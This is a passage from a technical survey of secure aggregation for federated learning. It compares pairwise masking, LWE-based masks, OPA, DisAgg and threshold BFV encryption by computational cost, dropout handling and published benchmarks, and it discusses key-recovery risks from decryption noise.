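A recent measurement in *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) comes close to this situation. The scheme aims to keep the finished model secret from the server, so the server only adds masked updates and relays messages, and each client removes the masks itself. With 100 clients and 80,000 parameters, almost exactly the size of the example network, a client took 3.28 seconds to mask its update and 3.31 seconds to unmask the sum, while the server took 8 milliseconds. The two client times match because each covers about 100 masks, which suggests that no client dropped out in this test.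 Each mask therefore took about 33 milliseconds in Python, some fifteen times as long as in the older Java code. At that rate, recovering from 30 dropouts would take each remaining client over a minute.

The difference between these two programs comes more from their software than from the protocol. Bonawitz and colleagues found that almost all the computing time went into expanding seeds. The 172.5 million numbers amount to 690 megabytes, and a processor with built-in AES encryption instructions can generate several gigabytes of this data per second on one core. Well-written code should therefore finish recovery in under a second, which is roughly the estimate for packed sharing. However, packed sharing takes about the same time no matter how many clients drop out, up to its limit.

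### Fewer pairs

Clients don't need a mask with everyone. In *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020) assign each client a small number of neighbours, and the client masks with and shares its keys with only those neighbours. Each client's work therefore grows polylogarithmically with the number of clients, N, rather than linearly. Zhou (2026), in *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, puts the typical number of neighbours at around log N.

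The graph of pairs must be connected. If it splits into clusters, the masks cancel within each cluster and reveal its partial sum. A client is fully exposed if all its neighbours are colluding or missing, because the colluders then know all its pairwise masks and recovery removes its personal mask.

This matters a good deal for small groups. Suppose 20 of the 100 clients collude, 30 others are missing, and each client has seven random neighbours (about log₂ 100). Each honest survivor then has a 0.67% chance of having no honest surviving neighbour. With 50 honest survivors, about one client would be exposed every three rounds.

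A sparse graph with 50 neighbours per client and a threshold of 21 would be safe. Twenty colluders can never rebuild a key, and recovery fails only if all 30 missing clients are neighbours of the same client, which has a chance of about one in 400 billion for any given client. Each client makes 51 masks instead of 100, and recovery takes about 1,130 instead of 2,170, so the sparse graph roughly halves the work for a group of this size. The savings grow with group size because the number of neighbours rises much more slowly than the number of clients.

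### A committee of helpers

Every recovery in Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol exposes the missing clients' private keys, so clients need new keys, and new shares of them, in each round. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) does the key agreement only once for the many consecutive rounds of a training run.

In Flamingo, each pair of clients agrees on a long-term secret at the start, then derives a fresh seed each round from that secret and the round number. Recovery reveals only the current round's seeds, so the long-term secrets stay usable. A small committee of users called decryptors, chosen with public randomness, holds the shares needed for recovery. Clients send shares only to this committee, and most can leave after sending their masked updates. Flamingo also uses a sparse graph, which pairs each client with only some of the others.

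The saving is in setup, shares and waiting. The server still has to regenerate one mask for each surviving neighbour of each missing client, and in a decentralised version every client would have to do the same. Fewer than a third of the committee's decryptors may be missing or colluding. According to *RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025), Flamingo also has to know the participants before training starts, so nobody can join later.

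*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of a missing decryptor. It extends Flamingo so that the server learns an entry of the sum only if enough clients contributed a non-zero value to it. Each client masks some of its entries again, using masks it has in common with each decryptor, and the decryptors release those masks entry by entry.

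With 256 clients, 40 decryptors and 5 million parameters, 10% of which were masked this way, the extension added 1.6 seconds to the user's time and 6.0 seconds to the server's. Recovery after 10% of the decryptors dropped out took 5.3 of those 6.0 seconds. Suimon and colleagues give this share as 80%, but by their own figures it is closer to 90%. It is a share of the time the extension adds, not of Flamingo's total server time. The study did not simulate clients dropping out.

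Four missing decryptors each shared a separate mask with each of 256 clients, so the server had to regenerate 1,024 masks of 500,000 numbers each, or 512 million numbers in total. When no decryptor dropped out, the server was about as fast as in plain Flamingo, regardless of how many entries had the extra mask. With 30% of the decryptors missing and 40% of the entries masked, it took 2.9 times as long. The users' time rose with the share of masked entries, to as much as 6.4 times that of Flamingo, but hardly changed with dropout.

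### Avoiding regeneration

Some newer designs have no pairwise masks to regenerate. In the scheme of Sultan and colleagues, a user's masks cancel across the messages it sends to several intermediate servers and a central aggregator, rather than across users, so a user who drops out leaves no masks to remove. With 1,000 users, 50,000 parameters and ten intermediate servers, the aggregator's time fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds as dropout rose from 0% to 30%, because it had fewer updates to add. Each user's time stayed at about 7.8 milliseconds. The scheme needs extra servers that must not all collude, and a decentralised group would have to find clients willing to act as those servers.

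*LightSecAgg* (2021) calls rebuilding pairwise masks a major bottleneck for large groups, even with a sparse graph. In its protocol, which needs no intermediate servers, each client draws a single mask and sends the others coded pieces of it. The surviving clients add up the pieces they hold from clients whose updates arrived, and the server decodes the sum of the masks from these totals in one step, without learning any individual mask. The server's work no longer depends on the number of missing clients multiplied by the number of survivors. But a mask is as long as the model, so each client must encode a vector of that length, as in packed sharing, though it can do this while training is still running.

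## Masks built from learning with errors

In LightSecAgg, clients have to encode masks as long as the model. They can't share short seeds instead, because ordinary pseudorandom generators don't preserve addition, so expanding the sum of two seeds doesn't give the sum of their two streams. With a generator that did preserve addition, clients could secret-share their seeds, rebuild only the sum of the seeds, and expand it into the sum of all the masks. Multiplying a short secret by a public matrix preserves addition, apart from a little noise.

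### The problem and the mask

The noise is what makes the masks secure, and the reason is a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Take a public matrix A of random numbers modulo q, with m rows and n columns, a secret vector s with n entries, and a noise vector e with m small entries. The problem is to find s from A and

b = A·s + e (mod q)

Without the noise, anyone could take n of the equations and solve them for the n unknowns by elimination. With the noise, elimination fails because it repeatedly multiplies and adds equations, which enlarges the noise until it hides the answer. Nobody knows an efficient way to find s for large n, even with a quantum computer. Regev also proved that, for suitable q, telling b apart from a vector of uniformly random numbers is as hard as finding s, so b can serve as a mask.

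Stevens, Skalka and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, turned this into a protocol. Client i has the update w_i, draws a secret s_i and noise e_i, and publishes

h_i = w_i + A·s_i + e_i (mod q)

Every client uses the same A, which costs no security. Secrets must be new each round, because subtracting two messages masked with the same secret would reveal the change in the client's update, up to noise. The published values add up to

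Σh = Σw + A·Σs + Σe

The clients also share their short secrets with packed Shamir sharing, add the shares, and recover only the sum of the secrets, Σs. Subtracting A·Σs leaves Σw + Σe, the sum of the updates with some noise. In the original protocol a server does this last step, but Ghavamipour and colleagues use the same kind of mask without a server, so every client does it.

### Three clients and a 3×2 matrix

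Suppose three clients each have an update of three numbers, each secret has two entries, q is 97, and A has the rows (12, 45), (83, 7) and (30, 64). The first entries of the updates are 5, −9 and 2, as in the earlier examples.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Sum modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update w | 5, 2, −3 | −9, 4, 6 | 2, 1, −5 | −2, 7, −2 |
| Secret s | 1, −2 | 2, 1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |
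| Noise e | 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, −1 | −1, 1, 0 | 0, 2, −2 |
| A·s | 19, 69, 96 | 69, 76, 27 | 26, 35, 65 | 17, 83, 91 |
| Published h | 25, 71, 92 | 60, 81, 32 | 27, 37, 60 | 15, 92, 87 |

The group rebuilds only the summed secret, (2, 2). It multiplies this by A to get (17, 83, 91), then subtracts the result from (15, 92, 87) to get (−2, 9, −4). This differs from the true sum, (−2, 7, −2), by the summed noise.

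The noise has to be there. Without it, someone who knew the first two numbers of client 1's update could subtract them, solve two equations for the two entries of the secret, and read the third number. (At this size an attacker could simply try every secret, noise or no noise.)

Dropout is easier to handle here than with pairwise masks, because the remaining clients have no masks to regenerate. If client 3 drops out before publishing, the other two add only each other's shares, recover (3, −1), and get (−3, 7, 1), where the true sum is (−4, 6, 3). If client 3's message arrives late, its secret is still hidden, so it needs no personal mask.

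A client's secret can leak if the survivors disagree about whose shares to add. If some clients add the shares of all three while others leave out client 3, and enough totals of both kinds circulate, anyone can rebuild both sums and subtract them to get client 3's secret. To prevent this, twice the threshold must exceed N + T, as in pairwise masking.

### 710 shared values in place of 79,510

For 478 clients, Stevens and colleagues use secrets of 710 entries. Breaking this takes at least 2^128 steps, according to an estimator that covers the known attacks. The modulus is about 31 million, just enough to hold the sum of 478 16-bit numbers. The secret must be longer when the modulus is larger relative to the noise, and their three parameter settings all use about 29 entries per bit of that ratio. By this rule, around 650 entries would be enough for 100 clients, but the counts here use 710.

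With T = 20 and K = 50, the 710 values fill 15 polynomials. Sharing them takes 105,000 modular multiplications, and recovering their sum takes about 50,000. The total is about a hundredth of the 16.7 million needed to share the whole update, and it stays the same if the model doubles in size.

Masking requires computing the product A·s, which for the example network takes 79,510 × 710, or about 56 million, multiply-adds. Recovery needs a second product of the same size. Without a server, each client computes both, for a total of 113 million multiply-adds, nearly seven times the count for packed sharing.

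A multiply-add in LWE masking takes less work than a modular multiplication in packed sharing. Stevens and colleagues draw the entries of s from the same narrow distribution as the noise, so the entries are small and the sum of a whole row of products fits in a 64-bit word. The client therefore takes one remainder per row instead of one per multiplication. LWE masking takes about 1,420 multiply-adds per parameter whether there are 100 clients or several hundred, while packed sharing takes 210 modular multiplications per parameter with 100 clients and grows in proportion to their number. LWE masking needs fewer operations than packed sharing above around 700 clients, or a little over 200 if we count word-sized products. With 100 clients, sharing only a short secret does not by itself reduce the arithmetic.

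The advantage of LWE masking over pairwise masking is that the work of unmasking is predictable. Computing A·Σs takes the same 56 million multiply-adds however many clients drop out, whereas removing pairwise masks takes about twenty times as much work when 30 clients drop out.

### Storing the matrix or rebuilding it

For a model of 0.3 megabytes, the matrix A takes up 226 megabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers. The clients can avoid storing it by agreeing on a public seed and expanding the matrix a few rows at a time, discarding each row after use. They then generate 226 megabytes for every product, about seven times the pseudorandom data that a client expands for its 100 masks in the pairwise scheme. This takes about a tenth of a second with AES instructions. Regenerating A therefore suits a phone as long as the model is small, while a machine with memory to spare can store it.

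Both options become more demanding in proportion to the size of the model. Mehmood and colleagues tested an LWE-type protocol with secrets of 2,048 entries and a 128-bit modulus, but left out a model with 1.1 million parameters because it needed too much memory. At those settings, the matrix alone would take up 36 gigabytes for that model.

Ring-LWE removes most of this burden by giving the matrix A a pattern. A is divided into n × n blocks. Each column in a block is the previous one shifted down one place, with the entry that wraps round to the top negated, so one column determines the whole block. Multiplying a block by s is the same as multiplying two polynomials, so the number-theoretic transform can be used.

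The fast transform needs n to be a power of two, so the secret s grows to 1,024 entries, and 78 blocks cover the example network. Clients can store the 78 polynomials in transformed form. Computing a mask then takes one transform of s, 78 pointwise products and 78 inverse transforms.

| For the example network | Plain LWE, n = 710 | Ring-LWE, n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Public numbers to store | 56.5 million (226 MB) | 79,872 (0.3 MB) |
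| Multiplications per mask | 56.5 million | 0.48 million |
| Values to secret-share | 710 | 1,024 |

Even counting each modular multiplication as three word-sized products, the ring version does about a fortieth of the work, which is also less than packed sharing of the whole update takes. It needs a prime q that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2,048, which the modulus for 478 clients happens to do. The pattern in the matrix might help an attacker, though nobody has found an attack that exploits it at these sizes.

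### The noise that stays in the sum

The group never learns Σe, so it must either accept the error or round it away. In the settings of Stevens and colleagues, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of about 1.3 units in the last place. The standard deviation of a sum of independent noise grows with the square root of the number of clients, so over 100 clients it is about 13 units. With 16 binary places, that is about 0.0002 in the sum and 0.000002 in the average, far too little to matter for training.

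Clients who want an exact sum can scale up their updates before masking them. In the small example, the noise in the sum is at most 3, so a factor of 8 is enough. The group would get (−16, 58, −18), round each entry to the nearest multiple of 8, and divide by 8 to recover exactly (−2, 7, −2). But 58 is more than half of 97, so q has to grow too. With 100 clients and the noise above, a factor of 256 would be comfortably large. It adds about 230 entries to the secret and eight bits to the modulus, so a 27-bit modulus would grow to 35 bits and no longer fit in a 32-bit word.

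Stevens and colleagues prefer to keep the noise and use it for differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Differentially private training usually clips each gradient, shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit C, and then adds Gaussian noise. If the sum needs noise of variance σ², each of N clients adds noise of variance σ²/N. This would protect a client poorly if anyone saw its update alone, but the mask prevents that. Colluding clients can subtract their own noise, so an honest majority guarantees only about half the planned variance.

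Hiding an update takes far less noise than differential privacy needed in the accuracy tests, where the privacy noise had a standard deviation of at least 1. Stevens and colleagues put the leftover LWE noise at 0.0409 for 128 clients. This looks too high, since it matches 128 times the noise width of 3.2, divided by the scaling factor of 10,000, whereas adding the noise as independent draws gives about 0.0014. A client can make the LWE noise large enough for both purposes, and the secret can then be shorter, because more noise makes the LWE problem harder.

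Regev's proof that LWE is as hard as standard lattice problems also does not cover the case n = 710. It requires a noise width above 2√n, which is 53 here, but the width used is 3.2. Stevens and colleagues say that no known attack exploits small constant noise, and that FrodoKEM, a candidate in NIST's competition for quantum-resistant encryption, makes a similar choice.

### The first measurements

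Stevens and colleagues timed the masking in single-threaded Python on a 4 GHz processor, with 100,000 numbers per update and semi-honest clients. They compared their results with the times Bonawitz and colleagues had published for pairwise masking with 500 and 1,000 clients.

| Clients | Missing | Client (s) | Server (s) | Server, pairwise masking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 478 | none | 0.080 | 0.31 | 2.0 |
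| 478 | 29% | 0.091 | 0.50 | 143.4 |
| 1,000 | none | 0.088 | 0.67 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 29% | 0.099 | 21.9 | 413.8 |

The client's time hardly changes with dropout or the number of clients, as expected from the counts. It is about 1.1 nanoseconds per multiply-add, so masking an update of the example network would take about 0.06 seconds, and unmasking the sum would take about as long. The client's 0.08 seconds probably doesn't include generating A, since 71 million random numbers would take much of that time to generate.

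The ratio of almost 300 in the second row overstates the lattice scheme's advantage. The pairwise times come from Java code on a 2017 set-up, where the server had to regenerate about 5.3 billion numbers. A program using AES instructions would need several seconds for this, so the advantage is probably closer to a factor of ten.

The 21.9 seconds in the last row is unexpectedly long. When clients are missing, the server can't use the fast transform to recover Σs and uses interpolation instead, which takes time proportional to the square of the number of clients. Going from 625 clients to 1,000 should therefore increase the time by a factor of 2.6. The measured time rose by a factor of 58, from 0.375 seconds to 21.9, which suggests a problem in the implementation at that setting rather than in the method.

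Stevens and colleagues tested accuracy separately. They trained in one process, wrote the noisy gradients to files, and fed those into the simulated protocol. An MNIST network with 26,000 parameters reached 98.7%, against 99.2% without noise. A network with 550,000 parameters reached 70.0% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, against 77.4% without noise. These losses in accuracy come from the privacy noise. They are close to those of differentially private training on a single trusted server, so the masking itself seems to have almost no effect on accuracy.

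### One message per client

In Stevens and colleagues' protocol, clients stay online after sending their updates to add shares. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) needs only one message per client per round. Each client sends the server its masked update, along with shares of its short secret encrypted for a small committee, and can then leave. Each committee member adds the shares it receives and sends the server the total in one message. The server reconstructs the sum of the secrets, expands it once into the combined mask, and subtracts that from the sum of the masked updates.

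The benchmarked version replaces random noise with rounding. The client computes A·s modulo a large q, scales the result down to a smaller modulus and drops the fraction, which serves as the noise. Adding two rounded masks introduces an error of at most 1, so the sum of N masks is off by at most N − 1. Clients scale up their updates to make room for this error, so the sum comes out exact. The scaling uses about seven bits of precision for 100 clients. With 1,000 clients, the server needed 0.31 seconds of computation.

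The server sees the sum of the clients' secrets, which could in principle help it work out an individual one. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou draw the secrets uniformly modulo q, so the sum of two honest clients' secrets is uniformly random and reveals nothing about either. In their LWE version, the leftover noise gives the server a further hint, so they rely on Hint-LWE, a variant known to be equivalent to ordinary LWE. They also describe a ring version.

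Colluders and dropouts together must make up less than a third of the committee, so that a dishonest server can't get two different sums out of it. If 1% of clients are malicious and 1% of the committee drops out, a random committee of 50 has at most about a one in 20,000 chance of breaking this limit. A group that expects 20% collusion and 30% dropout, like the one in the packed-sharing example, could not meet the limit with a committee of any size.

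One message does not require lattices. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) expands its masks from Diffie–Hellman secrets with an ordinary stream cipher and sends ciphertexts along with them. Its proof covers a server that colludes with all but two of the clients. DisAgg, the committee protocol of Mehmood and colleagues, uses neither LWE nor any other mask, since clients share the whole update with the committee. It is nonetheless the main published challenge to OPA. With 10,000 clients and 10,000 parameters it was about three times as fast, and with 1,000 parameters only 10% faster. For 100,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, the times in seconds were these:

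| Stage | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 51.0 | 14.0 |
| Client computation | 27.8 | 6.2 |
| Committee computation | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| Server computation | 211.2 | 8.9 |
| Estimated transmission | 8.1 | 17.4 |
| Total | 298.3 | 65.3 |

Generating the matrix A takes up most of OPA's setup time, and clients that stay for several rounds could reuse it. Even with setup excluded, DisAgg is 4.8 times as fast as OPA.

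This result is weaker evidence about LWE masking in general than it seems. A client in this test performs 205 million multiply-adds for its mask in 27.8 seconds, or about 136 nanoseconds each, over a hundred times the figure for Stevens and colleagues' code. Running 30 processes on one machine may explain some of the gap. The 128-bit modulus probably explains more, because its numbers don't fit in a machine word, whereas with a 25-bit modulus one word can hold the sum of a whole row of products. An LWE protocol with a small modulus might well be faster than DisAgg for the client, but Mehmood and colleagues did not test one.

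DisAgg can also be slower than OPA in small groups. Mehmood and colleagues simulated 100 clients training on CIFAR-10, a tenth of them on slow 3G connections. When the server waited for the slow clients, DisAgg took longer than OPA because its committee members have to download shares of every client's update. DisAgg was faster only when the server treated the slow clients as dropouts, which lowered accuracy after 30 rounds by about 1.5 percentage points.

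*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single server with several aggregators, some of which may cheat or stop. Clients still send one message, an LWE-masked update with encrypted shares of its secret, and the aggregators remove the masks among themselves. The noise left after unmasking also serves as the privacy noise, so the secret can be as short as 410 entries, depending on how much noise the privacy target requires. The aggregators work with separate clusters of clients, because if clusters overlapped, a cheating aggregator might obtain two sums that differ by a single client and subtract them.

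In their Python tests, which used 25,000 parameters and 1,000 clients by default, a client's cryptographic work depended only on the size of the model. In Stevens and colleagues' protocol, this work also grew steeply with the number of clients, who have to share secrets with one another. For clients with more data, the cryptography took about a tenth as long as the training.

Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, already includes a one-message protocol of the OPA type, contributed by Karthikeyan's group at the bank JPMorgan. Flower's *Secure aggregation, one shot* describes the protocol, which combines a generator that preserves addition with threshold secret sharing, and tolerates dropouts. The reported test trained a model on credit card fraud data with ten clients, too few to show how the computation grows with the number of clients.

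## BFV encryption under a key that no client holds alone

With LWE masks, every client draws a new secret each round and shares it out. With homomorphic encryption, the clients can set up one key and use it for the whole training run. Each client encrypts its update, anyone can add the ciphertexts, and the result decrypts to the sum of the updates. BFV, named after Brakerski, Fan and Vercauteren, does this for integers and is based on ring-LWE. In ordinary BFV, whoever holds the secret key can read every update. A group without a server has nobody to trust with the key, so the clients split it among themselves.

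### Encrypting, adding and decrypting

BFV works on polynomials with n coefficients, each a remainder modulo q. Products follow the rule Xⁿ = −1, which causes the same shifting and negating as the patterned matrix in ring-LWE masks. The secret key s is a polynomial whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1. For the public key, its owner draws a random polynomial a and small noise e, and publishes a together with

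b = −(a·s + e)

To encrypt a polynomial m, a client draws a small random polynomial u and two noise polynomials e_0 and e_1, and computes two halves:

c_0 = Δ·m + b·u + e_0

c_1 = a·u + e_1

The coefficients of m are remainders modulo a smaller number t, which plays the part of p in fixed-point encoding, and Δ is q/t rounded down. By the ring-LWE assumption, b·u + e_0 looks random to anyone without the key, so it masks the message. The holder of s computes

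c_0 + c_1·s = Δ·m + e_0 + e_1·s − e·u

The large terms containing a have cancelled, so dividing by Δ and rounding gives m, provided the remaining noise is smaller than about Δ/2. Adding two ciphertexts component by component adds both their messages and their noise.

Polynomials add coefficient by coefficient, so a client that only needs sums can put one number in each coefficient. Multiplying encrypted numbers requires a different encoding, which gives each ciphertext a set of slots that each hold one number. With 1,024 slots, the 79,510 parameters of the example network fill 78 ciphertexts, whereas with 2,048 numbers per ciphertext they would fill 39.

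At n = 2,048, one encryption takes three number-theoretic transforms and two pointwise products, or about 38,000 modular multiplications. Producing all 78 ciphertexts therefore takes about 3 million, less than a fifth of the work of packed sharing.

### Three clients with one joint key

Three clients agree on a = 2,311 + 4,058X, with q = 9,700 and t = 97, so Δ is 100. Each draws a key share s_i and noise e_i, and publishes b_i = −(a·s_i + e_i). The b_i add up to −(a·s + e), where s is the sum of the key shares and e is the sum of the noise. This sum is a valid public key for s, which nobody has computed. The updates are the first two entries from the LWE example.

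| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Sum modulo 9,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 5, 2 | −9, 4 | 2, 1 | −2, 7 |
| Key share s_i | 1, −1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | never computed |
| Public part b_i | 3330, 7953 | 4058, 7390 | 1747, 3330 | 9135, 8973 |
| Ciphertext half c_0 | 662, 8609 | 8074, 965 | 9336, 9074 | 8372, 8948 |
| Ciphertext half c_1 | 7954, 6369 | 4059, 7389 | 2311, 4057 | 4624, 8115 |
| Decryption share | 3042, 3489 | 1580, 4628 | 6210, 3045 | 1132, 1462 |

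Each client computes its decryption share by multiplying the summed c_1 by its key share and adding a little noise. Without that noise, anyone could work out the key share, because c_1 is public. Adding the decryption shares to the summed c_0 gives 9,504 and 10,410, which are −196 and 710 modulo 9,700. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives −2 and 7, the correct sums. If the noise had reached 50, rounding would have given the wrong integer.

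### How fast the noise grows

A joint key makes decryption noisier, because s and e are sums over all the clients. *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Hosseini, Chen and Khisti, 2025) bounds the noise in a sum of N ciphertexts by N·B·(2nN + 1), where B is the largest noise value a client can draw, usually 19. For 100 clients and n = 2,048, the bound is about 780 million. With the 27-bit t that the sums in the example need, a 58-bit q guarantees correct decryption.

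The bound assumes that every noise term takes its largest value with the worst sign. Treating the terms as independent draws gives the noise a standard deviation of about 17,000, and a 45-bit q would leave room for six standard deviations. By this estimate the typical noise doubles when the number of clients doubles, while the bound quadruples. A tight estimate saves computation by allowing a smaller q, since a larger q eventually requires a larger n at a fixed level of security.

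CKKS, the other ring-LWE scheme in common use, encrypts and adds in the same way but handles real numbers approximately. The client multiplies each weight by a scale Δ of its choice, and after decryption the group divides by Δ without rounding to an integer. The noise therefore stays in the result as a small error, which is below one ten-millionth for a 40-bit scale and noise of 100,000 and is harmless in training.

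### A round of D2-MHE

In D2-MHE, a BFV scheme by Xu, Li and colleagues, the joint key belongs to a neighbourhood, meaning one client and the clients connected to it. The fullest account is the 2023 journal version, *Secure Decentralized Image Classification with Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*.

1. During setup, every client generates an ordinary BFV key pair for itself. The members of each neighbourhood also draw key shares and add up their public parts, as in the example above.
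2. In each round, every client encrypts its current weights under the joint public key and sends the ciphertexts to its neighbours.
3. Each client computes the encrypted average of its neighbours' weights and its own.
4. It sends this encrypted average to its neighbours, who help convert it to the client's own key.
5. The client decrypts the average with its own secret key and takes its gradient step.

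Step 4 replaces the open decryption shares of the example, which would let any eavesdropper read the average. If the receiving client has the public key (b', a'), member k of the neighbourhood returns

h_0 = s_k·c_1 + b'·u_k + noise

h_1 = a'·u_k + noise

The first term is the decryption share, and the rest is an encryption of zero under the receiver's key. Adding c_0 to the sum of all the h_0 terms gives one half of a new ciphertext, and adding up the h_1 terms gives the other half. Only the receiver can decrypt the new ciphertext.

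Xu and colleagues also describe a joint procedure for resetting the noise, called bootstrapping, but a sum hardly ever needs it.

In the paper, a client sends one ciphertext to all its neighbours, which doesn't fit well with a separate key for every neighbourhood. A client with 20 neighbours belongs to 21 neighbourhoods, so it would have to encrypt its weights 21 times, making 1,638 ciphertexts for the example network instead of 78. Either way, decryption work grows with the number of neighbours, because a client computes conversion shares for every neighbourhood it belongs to.

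### The D2-MHE benchmark

The main test simulates 100 clients on one server at a connection rate of 20%. The BFV code builds on Microsoft's SEAL library and uses 1,024 slots. Xu and colleagues compare it with threshold Paillier encryption, whose key the clients also share. The times below are in seconds per client for one iteration with a batch of 256 images.

| Key size, dataset | Scheme | Initialisation | Encryption | Adding ciphertexts | Decryption | Total |
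|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2048, MNIST | D2-MHE | 0.66 | 9.96 | 0.54 | 15.04 | 26.20 |
| | Paillier | 2.93 | 21.93 | 1.27 | 33.41 | 59.54 |
| 2048, CIFAR-10 | D2-MHE | 0.67 | 23.98 | 1.31 | 36.23 | 62.19 |
| | Paillier | 3.01 | 43.69 | 2.48 | 57.24 | 106.42 |
| 2048, ImageNet | D2-MHE | 0.69 | 207.98 | 14.31 | 257.23 | 480.21 |
| | Paillier | 3.42 | 230.69 | 39.48 | 402.24 | 675.83 |
| 4096, MNIST | D2-MHE | 1.42 | 21.41 | 1.24 | 32.62 | 56.69 |
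| | Paillier | 18.98 | 139.25 | 2.38 | 148.98 | 309.59 |
| 4096, CIFAR-10 | D2-MHE | 1.41 | 51.56 | 2.99 | 78.55 | 134.51 |
| | Paillier | 19.24 | 335.28 | 5.75 | 358.68 | 718.95 |
| 4096, ImageNet | D2-MHE | 1.47 | 241.23 | 17.31 | 266.23 | 526.24 |
| | Paillier | 21.31 | 992.68 | 93.45 | 1,277.34 | 2,384.78 |

The totals include the one-off initialisation and leave out the training step. Without protection, an iteration took about 2.4 seconds on MNIST, 17 on CIFAR-10, and 49 or 58 on ImageNet, depending on the model. The two sets of ImageNet results can't isolate the effect of key size, because the smaller key protected EfficientNet-B0 and the larger key protected ResNet-18.

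Paillier took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as D2-MHE at the smaller key size and 4.5 to 5.5 times as long at the larger one. A longer Paillier key slows exponentiation, and Xu and colleagues also point out that BFV is better suited to processing many packed numbers at once. In every D2-MHE row, decryption takes more than half of the total. Adding ciphertexts takes at most 3.3%, so speeding it up would hardly shorten the round.

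Xu and colleagues raised the connection rate from 10% to 80%, keeping 100 clients and the larger key. They published the results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 only as curves. D2-MHE's lead over Paillier widened as clients gained neighbours, because the number of Paillier exponentiations grows linearly with the number of neighbours. If Paillier's total time grew in proportion, the 310 seconds measured for MNIST at a 20% connection rate would become about 1,240 seconds at 80%.

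D2-MHE noticeably reduced accuracy in only one of eight tests. On MNIST with 100 clients, it reached 91.18%, compared with 92.43% for unprotected training. BFV's noise probably did not cause the drop, because Paillier reached 91.14% in the same test. Three schemes that used differential privacy instead of encryption lost 4 to 7 percentage points on MNIST with 100 clients, and 9 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

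### When one neighbour is missing

Decryption in D2-MHE needs every key share. In the three-client example, if client 3 never sends its decryption share, the other two get 33 and −23 instead of −2 and 7. Decryption fails whether or not client 3's update is in the sum, because the key still includes that client's share.

In a sparse network, each client that drops out stops decryption for all its neighbours. Suppose every client has 20 random neighbours and 5 of 100 clients drop out. A surviving client then has a 32% chance that all its neighbours remain, so about two thirds of the survivors can't decrypt their averages.

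Hosseini and colleagues remove this weakness with threshold sharing, in a design for federated learning with a server. During setup, each client splits its key share among the clients with Shamir's scheme, one coefficient at a time. Each client then adds up the pieces it receives to get a Shamir share of the joint secret s. Any k clients can then decrypt. Each multiplies c_1 by its share and its interpolation weight, then adds noise. The clients that decrypt need not be the ones that sent updates, and k existing clients can produce a key share for a newcomer.

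With 100 clients and k = 75, decryption still works if 25 clients drop out, and 74 colluding clients cannot decrypt. For n = 8,192, sharing the key this way takes each client about 61 million modular multiplications. That is nearly four times the work of one round of packed sharing, but the clients do it only once.

Hosseini and colleagues timed the scheme with up to 200 clients, 25% dropout, vectors of 200,000 integers and 4,000 rounds. The time per round grew linearly with the number of clients, and the setup time grew quadratically. The pairwise masking of Bonawitz and colleagues was faster in small groups but much slower in large ones. Running a new setup in every round, for just the clients present, was also slower over a long training run. Hosseini and colleagues report these results, too, only as curves.

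In a separate test, eight clients trained a network of about 600,000 parameters on MNIST, and any four of them together could decrypt. An iteration took 12.3 seconds, compared with 2.1 without encryption. Hosseini and colleagues then had the clients compress their gradients with a random matrix before encrypting. Tenfold compression cut the iteration to 4.4 seconds, and 75-fold compression, which fits the whole gradient in one ciphertext, cut it to 2.9. Accuracy was 96.3% without encryption, 95.4% with encryption alone and 94.5% with encryption and 75-fold compression.

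### What a decryption gives away

Designers overlooked a weakness in joint decryption for years. Whoever adds up the decryption shares sees Δ·m plus the leftover noise before rounding. Anyone who learns a ciphertext's exact noise can subtract it and recover the key by Gaussian elimination, as in any LWE problem without noise.

Cryptographers knew that CKKS had this problem, since its decrypted results contain the noise. BFV can have it too, although cryptographers thought it was safe because rounding removes the noise. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González, 2026; first presented in 2024) describes two attacks that showed this. When BFV decryption fails with more than a negligible probability, the failures reveal the size of the noise, from which an attacker can recover the key. The attacks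 are especially dangerous when clients decrypt jointly.

The standard fix is smudging noise: each client adds enough noise to its decryption share to hide the ciphertext's own noise. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues follow a recommendation to make the smudging noise 2^64 times as large as the ciphertext's noise for 128-bit security.

D2-MHE probably adds too little noise during conversion, since it uses only noise of the ordinary size. The leftover noise contains the product e_1·s, and the receiving client knows part of e_1 because it drew that part itself. By comparing its own noise with the leftover in every ciphertext, a curious client can slightly improve its estimate of s each time. A rough calculation for 21 clients, n = 2,048 and 78 ciphertexts per round suggests that a few hundred rounds would reveal the joint key. The client could then decrypt each neighbour's weights separately, without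 departing from the protocol.

Hosseini and colleagues do include smudging noise, and their security proof requires it to be much larger than the ciphertext noise. But their tests use a 60-bit q. With 200 clients, the bound on the ciphertext noise is already about 2^33, so smudging noise 64 bits larger, as recommended, would exceed q. The timed version must have used much less, so its running times are too low for a fully protected scheme.

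For the example network with 100 clients, n = 8,192 and full smudging, q grows from about 60 bits to about 130, which is too long for one machine word. However, the larger n lets ten ciphertexts hold the whole update.

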